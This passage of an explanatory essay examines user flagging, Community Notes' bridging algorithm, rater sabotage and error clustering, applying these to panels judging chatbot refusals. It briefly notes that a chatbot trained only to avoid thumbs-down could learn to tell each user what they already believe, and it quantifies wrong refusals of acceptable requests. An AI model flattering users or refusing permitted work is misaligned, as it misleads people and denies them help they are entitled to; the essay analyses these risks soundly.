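| Flags on false headlines | 3,265 | 7,896 |
| Flags on true and entertainment headlines | 2,040 | 2,363 |
| Share of flags that were on false headlines | 61.5% | 77.0% |

Someone flagging at random would be right 37.5% of the time, because 30 of the 80 headlines were false. Assuming that everyone saw the whole page, the more political half flagged about 22% of the false headlines and 4% of the others, while the less political half flagged 9% and 3%. A flag from the more political half multiplied the odds that a headline was false by five to six, and a flag from the other half by less than three. Both multipliers are well below the 36 in the party experiment on abuse. The tasks differed, though, and readers can usually see a threat or a slur but often can't tell from a headline that it is false.

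A participant's odds of flagging a headline were about 25% higher when it favored the other party, whether the headline was true or false. Falsehood raised the odds nearly fivefold, whichever party the headline favored. The two effects barely altered each other, as one would expect if they came from separate motives.

The study's design probably made flaggers look more accurate than they are. The researchers asked people to help social media companies identify misinformation and required a reason for every flag. They also excluded 22 people who flagged more than 50 headlines, although platforms have to deal with such indiscriminate flaggers. They measured political motivation rather than manipulating it, and their measure included political knowledge, which may account for some of the accuracy.

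Evidence from Birdwatch, the pilot version of Community Notes, partly answers these doubts. MIT's business school reports that for their paper *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other*, Allen, Martel and Rand had professional fact-checkers review 57 tweets that Birdwatch contributors had flagged as misleading. At least one fact-checker agreed with the contributors on 86% of the tweets.

Martel and colleagues later had two fact-checkers assess 461 tweets from the first half of 2021 and found that 79.4% of the notes calling a tweet misleading matched the fact-checkers' verdict. The researchers could also infer most contributors' politics from the accounts those contributors followed.

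| Tweet that the contributor flagged | Share of flags |
|---|---|
| False, from the other side | 67.1% |
| True, from the other side | 16.2% |
| False, from the contributor's own side | 11.8% |
| True, from the contributor's own side | 4.8% |

About 83% of contributors' flags were on tweets that favored the other political side. Yet about 81% of those flags were correct, compared with 71% of flags on tweets that favored their own side. More extreme contributors wrote about twice as many notes as moderate ones, and both groups were right 79% of the time.

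Contributors were much more partisan about which tweets to check than about whether a tweet was false. If only one side took part, its flags could be accurate while its own falsehoods went unchecked. For the same reason, a count of flags against each party doesn't measure bias. *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) describes a large difference on X, which could come from what people post, what contributors choose to check, or both.

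The Birdwatch result might not hold for a one-click flag. Twitter had selected the contributors from applicants, and each flag required a written note. The sample of 461 tweets also overrepresented those with several notes. Nobody knows how many of the tweets that contributors saw and ignored were false, so the 79% applies only to flagged tweets.

### Who reports

Many people never flag anything, even when they have been recruited to do it. Twitter accepted 4,025 people into the Birdwatch pilot, and 74% of them had written no notes by the end of June 2021. In the paid survey, 31% of participants flagged no headlines. Martel and colleagues argue that too little flagging is a bigger obstacle than biased flagging, and that removing partisans from the survey would have eliminated about two-thirds of the flags.

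Quint et al. (2026) surveyed 699 people who had reported possibly illegal posts to REspect!, a German organization that forwards such reports to the police, and compared them with 1,353 people from a sample that roughly matched the German population. The reporters were much further to the left and more willing to restrict speech to protect people from harm. They were also unusually active in politics. 84% had signed a petition in the past year, and half had attended a protest. Most had used REspect! only once. A small group of frequent reporters, whose political views were more uniform, filed a disproportionate share of the reports.

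People who take the trouble to use an outside portal may be more committed than those who press a button on Facebook, and no more than 11% of the portal's reporters answered the survey in a typical month. The leftward tilt may well be specific to this portal, since Democrats and Republicans flagged at about the same rate in Martel's American survey. Whatever their politics, a small number of people can supply most of a platform's flags.

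If most flaggers share one view, enforcement can be uneven even when every reviewer is perfect. Suppose that four in five users of a forum share one view on abortion, and that everyone flags abuse at the rates in the first abortion experiment. If one randomly chosen user sees each abusive comment, users will flag 63% of the abuse aimed at the majority and 56% of the abuse aimed at the minority. Every removal will be correct, but a larger share of the abuse aimed at the minority will stay up.

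If three users see each comment and decide independently whether to flag it, the figures rise to 95% and 92%, because one flag is enough to start a review. The gap should close more slowly on a real platform, where far fewer people flag what they see. The unevenness could also matter more on Facebook and Instagram now, because Meta said in January 2025 that it would rely more on user reports before acting on less severe violations.

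### Organized reporting

Groups can also coordinate their reports. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Zhao and Chen on fans of Chinese celebrities who openly organized on Weibo, a social media platform, to get critical posts taken down. But group reporting isn't always abusive. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study by Riedl and Newell of Taylor Swift fans who reported fake pornographic images of the singer on X, the kind of content flags are meant to catch.

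In 2014 one person reported several hundred Facebook accounts, many belonging to drag performers, for using fake names. Facebook suspended many of the accounts under its rule requiring real names, although the performers' names were lawful and many had used them on the site for years without trouble. That October, Chris Cox, the company's product chief, apologized and said the rule was never meant to require legal names.

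Meta described a more political campaign in December 2021, when it removed a network of accounts in Vietnam. Its members had filed hundreds of false complaints against some activists and government critics, and thousands against others, to try to get them thrown off the platform.

These cases are good evidence that people try to use flags as a weapon, and the first is good evidence that it can work. They are weaker evidence that flags alone cause removals. Facebook's reviewers suspended the performers by applying a badly designed rule, and the flags determined whom they applied it to. To isolate the effect of flags, a researcher would need to compare similar acceptable posts with many flags and with few, ideally with the flags assigned at random. Neither the Italian data nor the experiments on abuse allow that comparison. Together they are much stronger evidence that flags direct a platform's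 attention than that many flags alone can get an acceptable post removed.

### Scoring the people who report

Facebook tried to separate good flags from bad ones by rating the people who sent them. Morris (2018), in *Facebook Is Rating How Trustworthy You Are*, reported that the company had begun to give users a trustworthiness score between zero and one. Tessa Lyons, who managed its work against misinformation, told the Washington Post that people often reported stories as false because they disagreed with them. According to the South China Morning Post's account of the same interview, others reported stories to target a particular publisher.

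Boing Boing quoted an example from Lyons in which a user reports an article as false and a fact-checker agrees. Facebook might then give that user's later reports more weight than those of someone who reports articles indiscriminately, including true ones. The company told Gizmodo that the score covered only people who had flagged something as false news, and that it was one signal among many. Reports from many trusted users could move a post up the fact-checkers' queue, and a spokesperson said the score did little else.

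A score like this should work well against people who flag everything they dislike, but it would do little about selective flagging. A Birdwatch contributor who checked only the other party's tweets and was right every time would earn a perfect score while ignoring every falsehood from their own side. A platform may still want those flags, as long as it also gets accurate ones from contributors on the other side.

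The score also depends on who settles the flagged cases. If fact-checkers misjudge a subject, people who share their mistake will gain influence and those who noticed it will lose some. A platform that stops using fact-checkers, as Meta did in the United States in 2025, needs another way to find out who was right.

### What a thumbs-down could mean

Chatbot replies don't usually spread the way news stories do, so partisans outside the conversation rarely see them and press thumbs down, which may be how La Repubblica collected its user reports. But a dislike is still ambiguous. A user who dislikes an answer about voter fraud might have found a factual error, or might have wanted to hear that the 2020 election was stolen. An accurate, neutral answer could annoy people on both sides, so a developer who trained the model only to avoid dislikes could end up teaching it to tell each user what that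 user already believes.

Flags on refusals are even harder to interpret, because people may resent a correct refusal about as much as a wrong one. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, the model declined 680 and was wrong about 490 of them, or 72%. Suppose that 10% of the wrongly refused users and 8% of the rightly refused users press thumbs down. The developer then receives 49 complaints about wrong refusals and about 15 about correct ones, so 76% of the complaints are justified, only slightly more than the 72% expected from picking refusals at random. If only 1% of the rightly refused users complained, the share would be 96%.

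A developer can improve on this by having the chatbot ask what was wrong after a thumbs-down. It could offer a few choices: the facts are wrong, the answer is one-sided, it should have answered, or it should have declined. It should also offer "I disagree with this," so that people who just dislike the reply can say so honestly. Facebook made a similar change in late 2015, when it began requiring people who reported a fake name to give specific reasons.

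People sometimes pick the wrong reason on purpose when they flag something. According to Lyons, Facebook users chose the false news option for stories they merely disagreed with. A developer therefore needs reviewers to check a random sample of complaints against the written policy. They should also check a random sample of unrated conversations, since most users will never press either button and some wrong refusals will draw no complaint.

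## Combining ratings from people who disagree

Reviewers who check complaints against a written policy won't always agree, so a developer also needs a rule for turning their judgments into one decision. The simplest rule is to count votes. A developer could also give each political side equal weight, or use a bridging algorithm like the one Community Notes uses.

These rules can rank the same notes differently. Suppose 100 people, 80 on one political side and 20 on the other, rate notes A and B as helpful or unhelpful.

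| | Larger side (80 raters) | Smaller side (20 raters) | Share of all raters | Average of the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find note A helpful | 72 (90%) | 2 (10%) | 74% | 50% |
| Find note B helpful | 52 (65%) | 13 (65%) | 65% | 65% |

A wins the vote count by 74% to 65%, but only because the side that likes it has four times as many raters. Giving each side equal weight, as if both had the same number of raters, puts B ahead by 65% to 50%.

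### Counting votes

The Birdwatch pilot began with a strict vote count. According to *The Making of Community Notes*, by Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful." Neither A nor B would have met that threshold.

A high bar still gives a small group little protection from a large one. A note that pleased all 80 raters on the larger side and only four of the 20 on the smaller side would have scored exactly 84%. Baxter and colleagues, who built the system, also worried about manipulation, because they were making the ratings and code public and anyone could have worked out how many friendly votes a note needed.

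### Balancing the panel

A balanced panel has equal numbers from each side, or weights the votes as if it did. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which small, politically balanced groups rated the accuracy of headlines. Their ratings predicted whether most professional fact-checkers would call a headline true.

*Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues, 2023) tested mixed teams on the simpler question of whether a post is political. The researchers told American crowd workers that they were moderating a website that banned political content. The posts came from accounts that Twitter had linked to a Russian disinformation campaign. Two or three workers judged each post, and the researchers compared a majority vote with a "one-yes" rule, which labels a post political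 if at least one worker does.

Majority voting was no more precise overall than relying on individual workers. Under the one-yes rule, teams with mixed party affiliations had more than twice the odds of being right compared with single-affiliation teams. But the researchers left each team's makeup to chance, and a team of three is more likely to be mixed than a team of two, so some of the advantage may have come from team size.

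Individuals found about 70% of the political posts, but teams using the one-yes rule, under which any member can label a post political, found only about 40%. This is puzzling because the rule should make a team miss fewer political posts than its members would alone. The exact figures are therefore hard to rely on.

Whether people know each other's politics also seems to matter. In *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026), 432 Democrats and Republicans wrote notes on political posts, first alone and then in pairs. Experts scored the notes from 0 to 10. Working in pairs raised the score by 0.76 points when partners did not know each other's party, but by only 0.16 when they did.

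On posts from Republican accounts, mixed pairs improved their notes by 0.78 points, compared with 0.11 for pairs of Republicans. On posts from Democratic accounts, the makeup of the pair made no clear difference. A developer could easily hide party labels when reviewers discuss a case, although writing a note together is not the same as voting on a refusal.

Balancing also has drawbacks. The developer needs to know which side each person is on, and many people don't fit either. Equal weighting also gives each member of a small group more influence. In the example, one vote from the smaller side counts as much as four from the larger. If three of B's 13 supporters on the smaller side changed their minds, its equal-weight score would drop from 65% to 57.5%. If three supporters on the larger side did the same, it would drop by less than two points.

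### The Community Notes formula

Community Notes doesn't ask contributors for their party. It infers who usually disagrees with whom from their past ratings, using a formula that Wojcik and colleagues developed at Twitter:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The letter *u* stands for the user who rates, and *n* stands for the note.

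| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *μ* | How readily raters in general call notes helpful |
| *i*ᵤ | How lenient this rater is compared with others |
| *i*ₙ | How helpful the note is after allowing for the other terms |
| *f*ᵤ | The rater's position on a line of disagreement, with zero in the middle |
| *f*ₙ | The note's position on the same line |

The product of the last two terms is positive and raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero. When they are on opposite sides, it is negative and lowers the prediction. Software adjusts all the values together until the predictions match the actual ratings as closely as possible. People who rate the same notes alike end up near each other on the line, and in practice the line roughly follows the left-right divide.

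To apply this to note A, suppose the software has placed everyone on the larger side at +0.5 and everyone on the smaller side at −0.5. Suppose also that all the raters are equally lenient, so *i*ᵤ is zero. For *μ* we can use 0.17, the value that Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, obtained from X's full data. The values that fit A's ratings are then *i*ₙ = 0.33 and *f*ₙ = 0.8:

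- Larger side: 0.17 + 0.33 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.90
- Smaller side: 0.17 + 0.33 + (−0.5 × 0.8) = 0.10

The common part of note A's rating is 0.17 + 0.33 = 0.50, the average of the two sides. The partisan part adds 0.40 on one side and subtracts 0.40 on the other. Note B has no partisan part (*f*ₙ is zero) because both sides like it equally. Its *i*ₙ is 0.48, so its rating is 0.17 + 0.48 = 0.65 for everyone.

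X shows a note if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40 and *f*ₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5. B passes both tests and A fails both. With raters at +0.5 and −0.5, the limit on *f*ₙ requires the two sides' approval rates to differ by less than 50 percentage points.

These tests do not require a majority on each side. If nine of the 20 people on the smaller side had liked A, instead of two, its *i*ₙ would be about 0.51 and its *f*ₙ 0.45, so it would pass both tests even though most of that side disliked it. X's full system has further checks that might still stop it, including a minimum ratio of helpful to unhelpful ratings.

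In a case this simple, bridging produces the same ranking as a balanced panel. Its advantages are that nobody has to declare a party and that it can discount praise from people who praise everything.

### Penalizing some explanations more than others

Many notes have few ratings, often from only one side, so several sets of values may fit them about equally well. Wojcik and colleagues handle this with regularization, which adds a penalty for large values. The software minimizes

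Σ(actual − predicted)² + 0.15 × (*μ*² + Σ*i*ᵤ² + Σ*i*ₙ²) + 0.03 × (Σ*f*ᵤ² + Σ*f*ₙ²)

where Σ means a sum over all ratings, raters or notes. The penalty on the *i* terms is five times the penalty on the *f* terms, so the software prefers to explain a rating by shared viewpoint and credits the note's helpfulness only when viewpoint can't account for the praise.

Suppose ten people, all at +0.5, call a note helpful and nobody from the other side rates it. The formula's output has to rise from 0.17 to nearly 1, through a higher *i*ₙ, a higher *f*ₙ or both. With equal penalties and the raters' positions held fixed, *i*ₙ would be about 0.66 and *f*ₙ 0.33, so the note would pass. With the actual penalties, *i*ₙ is about 0.37 and *f*ₙ 0.92, so the note fails. Wojcik and colleagues accepted that this would hold back some good notes because they considered it worse to show bad ones.

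The system then gives notes provisional verdicts, removes raters whose early ratings match fewer than about two-thirds of those verdicts, and fits the formula again. In the 2022 version, this check and a similar one on note authors removed about half of the raters.

Under the original rules, a note with an *i*ₙ of −0.08 or below counts as not helpful, and one between −0.08 and 0.40 needs more ratings. Note A, at 0.33, would remain undecided even though a majority would approve it. This is probably the most common way bridging and majority voting differ. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) reports that, in a replay of the ratings on 1,670 notes, a majority vote matched Community Notes' verdict 99.1% of the time. But the replay covered only notes that Community Notes had already found helpful or not helpful, so it left out undecided notes like A.

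### More than one line of disagreement

The formula places each person on a single scale, but two people who vote the same way may disagree about whether to believe a public health agency. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the formula to 212.9 million ratings and placed every rater and note on a second scale as well. They interpret the first scale as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions.

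The second position reduced the error in predicting ratings withheld from the software by 6.0%, while a third reduced it by only another 0.3%. The researchers also showed that the second position was more than a label for certain topics, because positions estimated without any notes about COVID or Ukraine still helped predict how the same people would rate notes on both subjects. The name "trust in institutions" is less certain, since it comes from the topics that stand out on the line rather than from asking raters what they trust.

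Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those near the middle of the second line but only 11.7% of those farthest from the middle. Adding a second line to the formula wouldn't by itself get the farthest notes published, because their *i*ₙ was low in both versions, and some may be worse notes. X would also have to decide whether a note must bridge both divides, which is stricter than the present rule, or either one, which is looser.

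A developer who balances a panel by party could have the same problem. A panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans might still consist mostly of people who trust health agencies. The developer couldn't tell this from the party labels, and the imbalance could easily affect which medical questions the model refuses.

### Twitter's switch from votes to bridging

Twitter replaced the 84% rule with bridging on February 28, 2022, and used a banner on the rating page to tell contributors that a majority no longer decided the outcome. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it, using 8,805 notes.

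They drew a network with a positive tie from one contributor to another if the first usually rated the second's notes as helpful, and a negative tie if the first usually did not. They then measured how neatly the network split into two hostile camps, on a scale where 0 is what randomly placed positive and negative ties would produce and 1 is a perfect split. Contributors became more critical of each other (the share of negative ties rose from 32% to 39%), but less along partisan lines (the score fell from 0.740 to 0.649).

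The network results were similar when the researchers looked only at people who had contributed in both periods, so newcomers don't explain them. Something else that happened in 2022 could still explain them, because no comparison group kept the old rule. Bertani and colleagues suggest that contributors became more negative because calling a note unhelpful is an easy way to build the rating record they need before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Twitter introduced that requirement only in September 2022, the last month of the data, which counts against this explanation.

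Bridging also gave verdicts on a smaller share of notes than the 84% rule had, although the share grew over the following months. It is less clear whether the notes got better. Ten outside evaluators judged each of 160 notes, half from before the switch and half from after, and the average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.155); chance alone would produce one at least this large about 15% of the time. Bertani and colleagues drew the notes at random, whether or not the system had approved them, so their comparison tests whether people wrote better notes after the switch, not whether bridging selected better ones.

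The surveys by Wojcik and colleagues are more useful for comparing ways to select notes. In December 2021, Twitter users saw misleading tweets, some with a note and some without. Notes selected by bridging made people 41% less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 22% for notes that passed the 84% rule. Republicans found the bridging notes about ten percentage points more helpful, and Democrats about three.

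Twitter's team used this survey to choose between several algorithms, so the winner's result may have been partly luck. In a second survey in April 2022, notes selected by the winning algorithm reduced agreement by a smaller amount, 26%, though the threshold for including notes was also lower. The second survey did not retest the 84% rule. The evidence favors bridging over a supermajority vote, but by an uncertain margin.

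### Agreement and conformity

Less partisan rating is good news if people are judging notes on their merits, but they may also have learned to guess the verdict. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings from before and after September 2022, when Twitter began rewarding raters for matching the verdict. The share of raters on the minority side of the line fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the middle.

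The researchers interpret this as strategic conformity. People who had been rating before the change shifted more than those who joined afterward, which supports their view, though other changes on the platform could have contributed. The same thing could happen on a developer's panel. If the developer pays or promotes raters for agreeing with the final decision, a rater who thinks the model should have answered may vote to refuse because they expect the others to.

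Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting people by consistency instead. After fitting the formula, they measure how far each person's ratings stray from its predictions and give more weight to those who stray less. Someone who often disagrees with the majority but does so predictably therefore keeps their influence. They found that this weighting predicted unseen ratings better than the existing system.

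A rater can be consistent without having good judgment. Someone who approves every note from their own side and rejects every note from the other is easy to predict, and could do well under this scheme. A developer would also need to check raters against some cases that the written policy clearly settles.

### Missing ratings and sabotage

X's records don't include each note's true quality, so Truong and colleagues simulated notes and raters and ran X's published code on the resulting ratings.

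The first simulation had 2,000 raters who each rated all 2,000 notes, and the system suppressed 1.3% of the helpful ones. The second had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with the ratings spread as unevenly as they are on X. The average person rated about 170 notes, less than 1% of the total. The system suppressed more than 40% of the helpful notes in every charted condition, although the paper's discussion gives 30–40% for the mildest. When raters differed greatly in leniency, it suppressed more than 80%.

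With so few ratings, the software can't reliably distinguish a good note from a mediocre one that drew generous raters by chance. The regularization penalties also hold down the scores of notes with few ratings. Missing ratings may not explain the entire jump, though, because note quality also varied more in the larger simulation.

Truong and colleagues next added saboteurs, who rated poor notes honestly but marked down good ones. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the system showed only unhelpful notes. The filter for unreliable raters removed most saboteurs while they were rare. Once there were enough of them to change the provisional verdicts, their ratings matched those verdicts, so the filter no longer removed them.

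Saboteurs who targeted only notes with one political leaning had to make up about 20% of raters to block all the good notes on that side, and this didn't affect notes on the other side. A smaller group was enough if the honest raters were polarized or mostly rated notes from one side. In the worst case, about 5% was enough.

A simulation like this can measure errors exactly because the researchers set each note's true quality. It can also isolate a cause, for instance by adding saboteurs and changing nothing else. Truong and colleagues even gave the algorithm an advantage by having raters disagree along a single line, as the formula assumes. The algorithm still failed so often that the results are a serious warning about relying on sparse ratings.

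But the simulation can't establish that X suppresses 40% of its helpful notes. That figure depends on how quality, leniency and bias vary among the simulated notes and raters, and the researchers acknowledge that more than one combination of settings reproduces the real mix of ratings. Without saboteurs, their system showed about 20% of notes, but Andreou and Sirivianos found that X shows about 11% of notes that have at least five ratings. The simulated crowd therefore differs from the real one in some important way.

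It is also unrealistic that the saboteurs always know which notes are helpful. 12% of X's roughly one million active raters would be more than 120,000 people. A small group might do as much damage to a single note, because half of all notes with at least five ratings have 37 or fewer. Truong and colleagues distributed their saboteurs at random, so they did not test a targeted attack like that.

A developer that hires and checks its own raters faces less risk of sabotage than X does. Sparse ratings could be a bigger problem, because people word requests in so many ways that a panel will see very few of the exact requests they make.

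### When the sides don't agree

A rule that requires agreement needs a default for when there is none. On Community Notes, the default is that no note appears and the post stands, and Meta follows the same rule. On X, non-publication is by far the most common outcome. Truong and colleagues report that only 8.3% of the notes submitted there between January 2021 and January 2025 were published.

Baxter and colleagues defend this default. They argue that if people who usually disagree can't agree on a note, it probably won't change many minds, even if it is correct. Showing it could also make the system look biased and reduce trust in other notes.

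It isn't obvious how to apply this default to a chatbot. A note provides information, as an answer does, so perhaps a model should need approval from both sides before it answers. But a note also intervenes in what someone else is doing, as a refusal does. By that comparison, the model should need approval from both sides before it refuses.

The choice can reverse the outcome for a request like the opinion piece arguing that mail voting invites fraud, even when the panel's votes stay the same. Suppose a developer asks a panel whether the model should write it, and 80% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats say yes. If answering requires a majority of each party, the model refuses, because only 35% of Democrats approve. If refusing requires a majority of each party, the model writes the piece, because only 20% of Republicans want a refusal.

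With two more requests and equally invented votes, the pattern is easy to see.

| Request | Republicans who say answer | Democrats who say answer | If answering needs both parties | If refusing needs both parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an article against mail voting | 80% | 35% | Refuses | Answers |
| Summarize research on photo ID laws and turnout | 85% | 80% | Answers | Answers |
| Write texts giving voters the wrong election date | 6% | 4% | Refuses | Refuses |

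The default changes the result only when the parties disagree, as they often will on contested topics. In the survey by Appel and colleagues, Democrats were about twice as likely as Republicans to want a false headline removed. If opinions about refusals split similarly, a model that needs both parties' approval to answer would refuse on many of the subjects people argue about most.

Either rule gives each party a veto. When answers need approval, a party that wants a scandal forgotten can stop the model from discussing it by withholding votes. Under this rule, saboteurs like those in the simulation would cause more refusals. When refusals need approval, a party whose members enjoy seeing their opponents abused can withhold votes to keep the model writing that abuse.

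The better default depends on which mistake would do more harm. For the article on mail voting, where a wrong answer would do little harm, it makes sense to require agreement before refusing. For hundreds of versions aimed at frightened elderly voters, the developer has a stronger case for requiring agreement before answering. A developer could therefore set a default for each type of request instead of adopting one for everything political.

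Questions with settled answers should not go to such a vote. If most of one party's panelists objected to an accurate answer about who won the 2020 election, a model that needed their approval would have to withhold it. Baxter and colleagues' argument for holding back a correct but divisive note is weaker for a chatbot's answers. A note appears to everyone who sees the post, including many who didn't ask for it and may resent it, while a chatbot's answer goes to one person who asked and may well learn from it even if half the panel thinks it unfair.

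Developers should also distinguish disagreement from a lack of ratings, although Community Notes gives both the same label. They need to choose a default response to a request that has divided 200 panelists, but if nobody has rated a request, the model can follow the written policy until a panel does. Community Notes can wait for ratings, and a note takes 26 hours on average to appear. Because a chatbot has to respond within seconds, its developer must choose the default before anyone asks.

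## Where moderation errors cluster

Whatever default a developer chooses, the model will make more mistakes on some kinds of requests than others, and an average can hide the difference. In the earlier example, the model wrongly refused 490 of 9,800 acceptable requests, or 5%. Suppose 800 of those requests were about elections and the model refused 320 of them. It would have wrongly refused 40% of acceptable election requests and about 2% of the rest, but the overall rate would still be 5%.

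Outside researchers have used X's public data to look for clusters like this in Community Notes.

### Elections and scams

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025, revised March 2026) analyzed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*. X showed 12% of the notes that called a post misleading. The researchers used keywords to find notes about four national elections, then compared them with all notes from the same period, from a month before each vote to a week after it.

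| Election | Election notes that X showed | All notes that X showed | Election rate divided by overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% | 0.47 |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% | 0.75 |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% | 0.76 |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% | 0.72 |

By comparison, X showed 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation. Neither party has a reason to defend a fake giveaway, so raters who usually disagree can easily agree on a note about one.

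These rates measure how often X displays notes, not how often it suppresses good ones. People may write worse notes during a campaign, for instance by arguing with an opinion instead of correcting a fact, and X should withhold those.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that wants tougher regulation of platforms, checked the accuracy of election notes before the 2024 US vote. For *Rated Not Helpful*, its researchers searched for notes about voting, kept English-language posts whose notes had at least 150 ratings in total, and matched the posts to published fact-checks. This left 283 misleading posts. On 209 of them (74%), someone had written an accurate note that X did not show.

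Of the 283 misleading posts, 209 (74%) had an accurate note that X did not show. The group's headline wrongly presents that figure as the share of accurate notes that went unshown. X displayed a note on only 20 of the posts. If those 20 notes were accurate and the other 54 posts had no accurate note, X withheld the correction on 209 of the 229 posts that had one, or 91%.

Neither figure describes election notes in general, because posts whose notes attract 150 ratings are probably unusually contentious. The researchers also recorded each post's view count, so they presumably missed posts that their authors had already deleted. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that authors had deleted 33% of posts with a displayed note, compared with 15% of posts whose notes X had not shown. A sample of surviving posts therefore leaves out many of the system's successes. Still, 209 posts with an accurate but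 hidden note are good evidence that poor writing doesn't fully explain the low display rate for election notes.

The false rumor about Spencer Pratt's votes in Los Angeles illustrates another cause. In June 2026, posts claimed that Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. The Associated Press's automated feed had added the candidates' votes in two batches a minute apart, and Pratt's 21,870 were in the second. Agents of Influence's *Why X's Community Notes Is Struggling* (2026), a newsletter article, counts 60 notes, 51 of them accurate, on 29 of these posts. None of the notes had appeared when the author checked, though one did later. Nearly all had plenty of ratings but no agreement among raters, so recruiting more raters of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped.

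Some errors happen before anyone rates a note. X lets ordinary users request notes on posts. In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 98,685 English-language posts that each had at least five requests. Their counts imply that about 47% of the political posts received a note, compared with 57% of the others. An auditor who looked only at the notes would miss the posts that never got one.

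A change in the overall share of notes shown can also be misleading. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that between September 2025 and March 2026, X showed 18.0% of notes written by AI accounts and 8.9% of those written by people. AI accounts wrote 7.4% of the notes, so the overall rate was about 9.6%. If they had written half, the overall rate would have risen to about 13.5% without either group doing any better, and election notes might have been no more likely to be shown than before.

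### Notes that vanish

X keeps counting ratings after it displays a note and can later withdraw the note. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between December 2022 and June 2024. X later withdrew 13,202 of them, or 30.2%.

Notes on political posts had about 18% higher odds of vanishing than notes on other posts, and notes on health posts had about 17% higher odds. Notes on science posts had 31% lower odds. For a note with a 30% chance of vanishing, 18% higher odds would raise the chance to about 34%. That increase is real but much smaller than the gap between election notes and scam notes in how often they were displayed at all.

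To see why notes vanish, the researchers compared ratings from the four hours before a note was displayed with those from the four hours after. Ratings arrived 39% faster as soon as a note appeared, with an increase of 90% for notes that later vanished and 17% for notes that lasted. After display, ratings became more favorable among people who had usually agreed with the note's author in the past, and less favorable among those who had usually disagreed.

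The opposed raters supplied only 8% of the ratings in those eight hours, and most notes still received more approval than disapproval. But under bridging, a few negative ratings from the other side can outweigh many positive ones from the author's side. When Chuai and colleagues reran X's algorithm without the opposed raters' later ratings, helpfulness scores rose, most of all for the notes that had vanished. They conclude that notes vanish more because of partisan or strategic rating than because they are bad.

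The rerun is good evidence that the opposed ratings affected the outcome, but not that they were wrong. Leaving out the people most likely to object would improve almost any note's score. If X displayed a note before many people on the other side had seen it, withdrawing it may have corrected a premature decision. Chance probably also contributes to withdrawals, since some notes reach the threshold through a lucky run of early ratings and then drop below it.

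The opposed raters also turned against notes that cited high-quality sources, which fits the partisan explanation better. But a well-sourced note can still miss the point of a post, so an auditor would need to read a random sample of the vanished notes to settle the question. An auditor of a panel that judges refusals should compare the panel's early verdicts with its later ones. A developer who trains a model on the early verdicts may teach it decisions that the panel would have reversed a week later.

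### Whose posts come down

Errors can also depend on who wrote the post. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that among posts with proposed notes, only 3% of Elon Musk's and less than 0.1% of those from Kamala Harris's campaign account ended up displaying one. Parody and entertainment accounts had much higher rates. Famous politicians may attract more frivolous notes, but they also have more supporters willing to vote down good ones.

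In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences for Conservative, Transgender, and Black Social Media Users*, Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) surveyed social media users about the removal of their posts and accounts. Conservative, transgender and Black participants reported more removals than other participants, but the reasons differed among the three groups.

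Conservatives often described losing posts that platforms had classed as offensive, hate speech or misinformation, including misinformation about COVID. The researchers concluded that many of these removals followed the platforms' rules. Transgender participants often lost posts about transgender and queer issues, or posts that platforms had classed as adult content even though they followed the guidelines, and Black participants often lost posts about racism and racial justice. These removals were often mistaken or at least debatable.

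An auditor who compared only the number of removals would have put all three groups in the same category. However, the survey relied on people's accounts of their own posts, and someone whose post was removed may not describe it fairly. A platform's auditor can avoid this problem by reading the posts.

### Unequal rates and bias

If one group breaks a rule more often than another, an even-handed reviewer will remove more of its posts. This is the base-rate objection to claims of bias. Suppose two groups each publish 10,000 posts, and the reviewer catches 80% of rule-breaking posts and wrongly removes 1% of acceptable ones in both groups.

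| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rule | 1,000 | 400 |
| Correct removals | 800 | 320 |
| Wrong removals | 90 | 96 |
| Total removals | 890 | 416 |
| Share of removals that are wrong | 10% | 23% |

Group A loses more than twice as many posts as Group B, even though the reviewer treats both groups identically. Group B could also make a misleading complaint, because its removals are more than twice as likely to be mistaken. That happens only because Group B has fewer rule-breaking posts.

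Equal totals don't prove fairness either. If the reviewer removed 416 posts from each group, far more of Group A's violating posts would stay up. To test for bias, an auditor has to compare the two error rates, here 80% and 1%, which means checking a sample of the posts that stayed up as well as those that were removed.

The largest test of this objection on Community Notes concerns American political parties. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied 218,382 notes from January 2023 to June 2024 on posts by people whose politics they could infer. Of the notes that reached helpful status, 13,658 were on Republicans' posts and 5,911 on Democrats', a ratio of 2.3 to 1.

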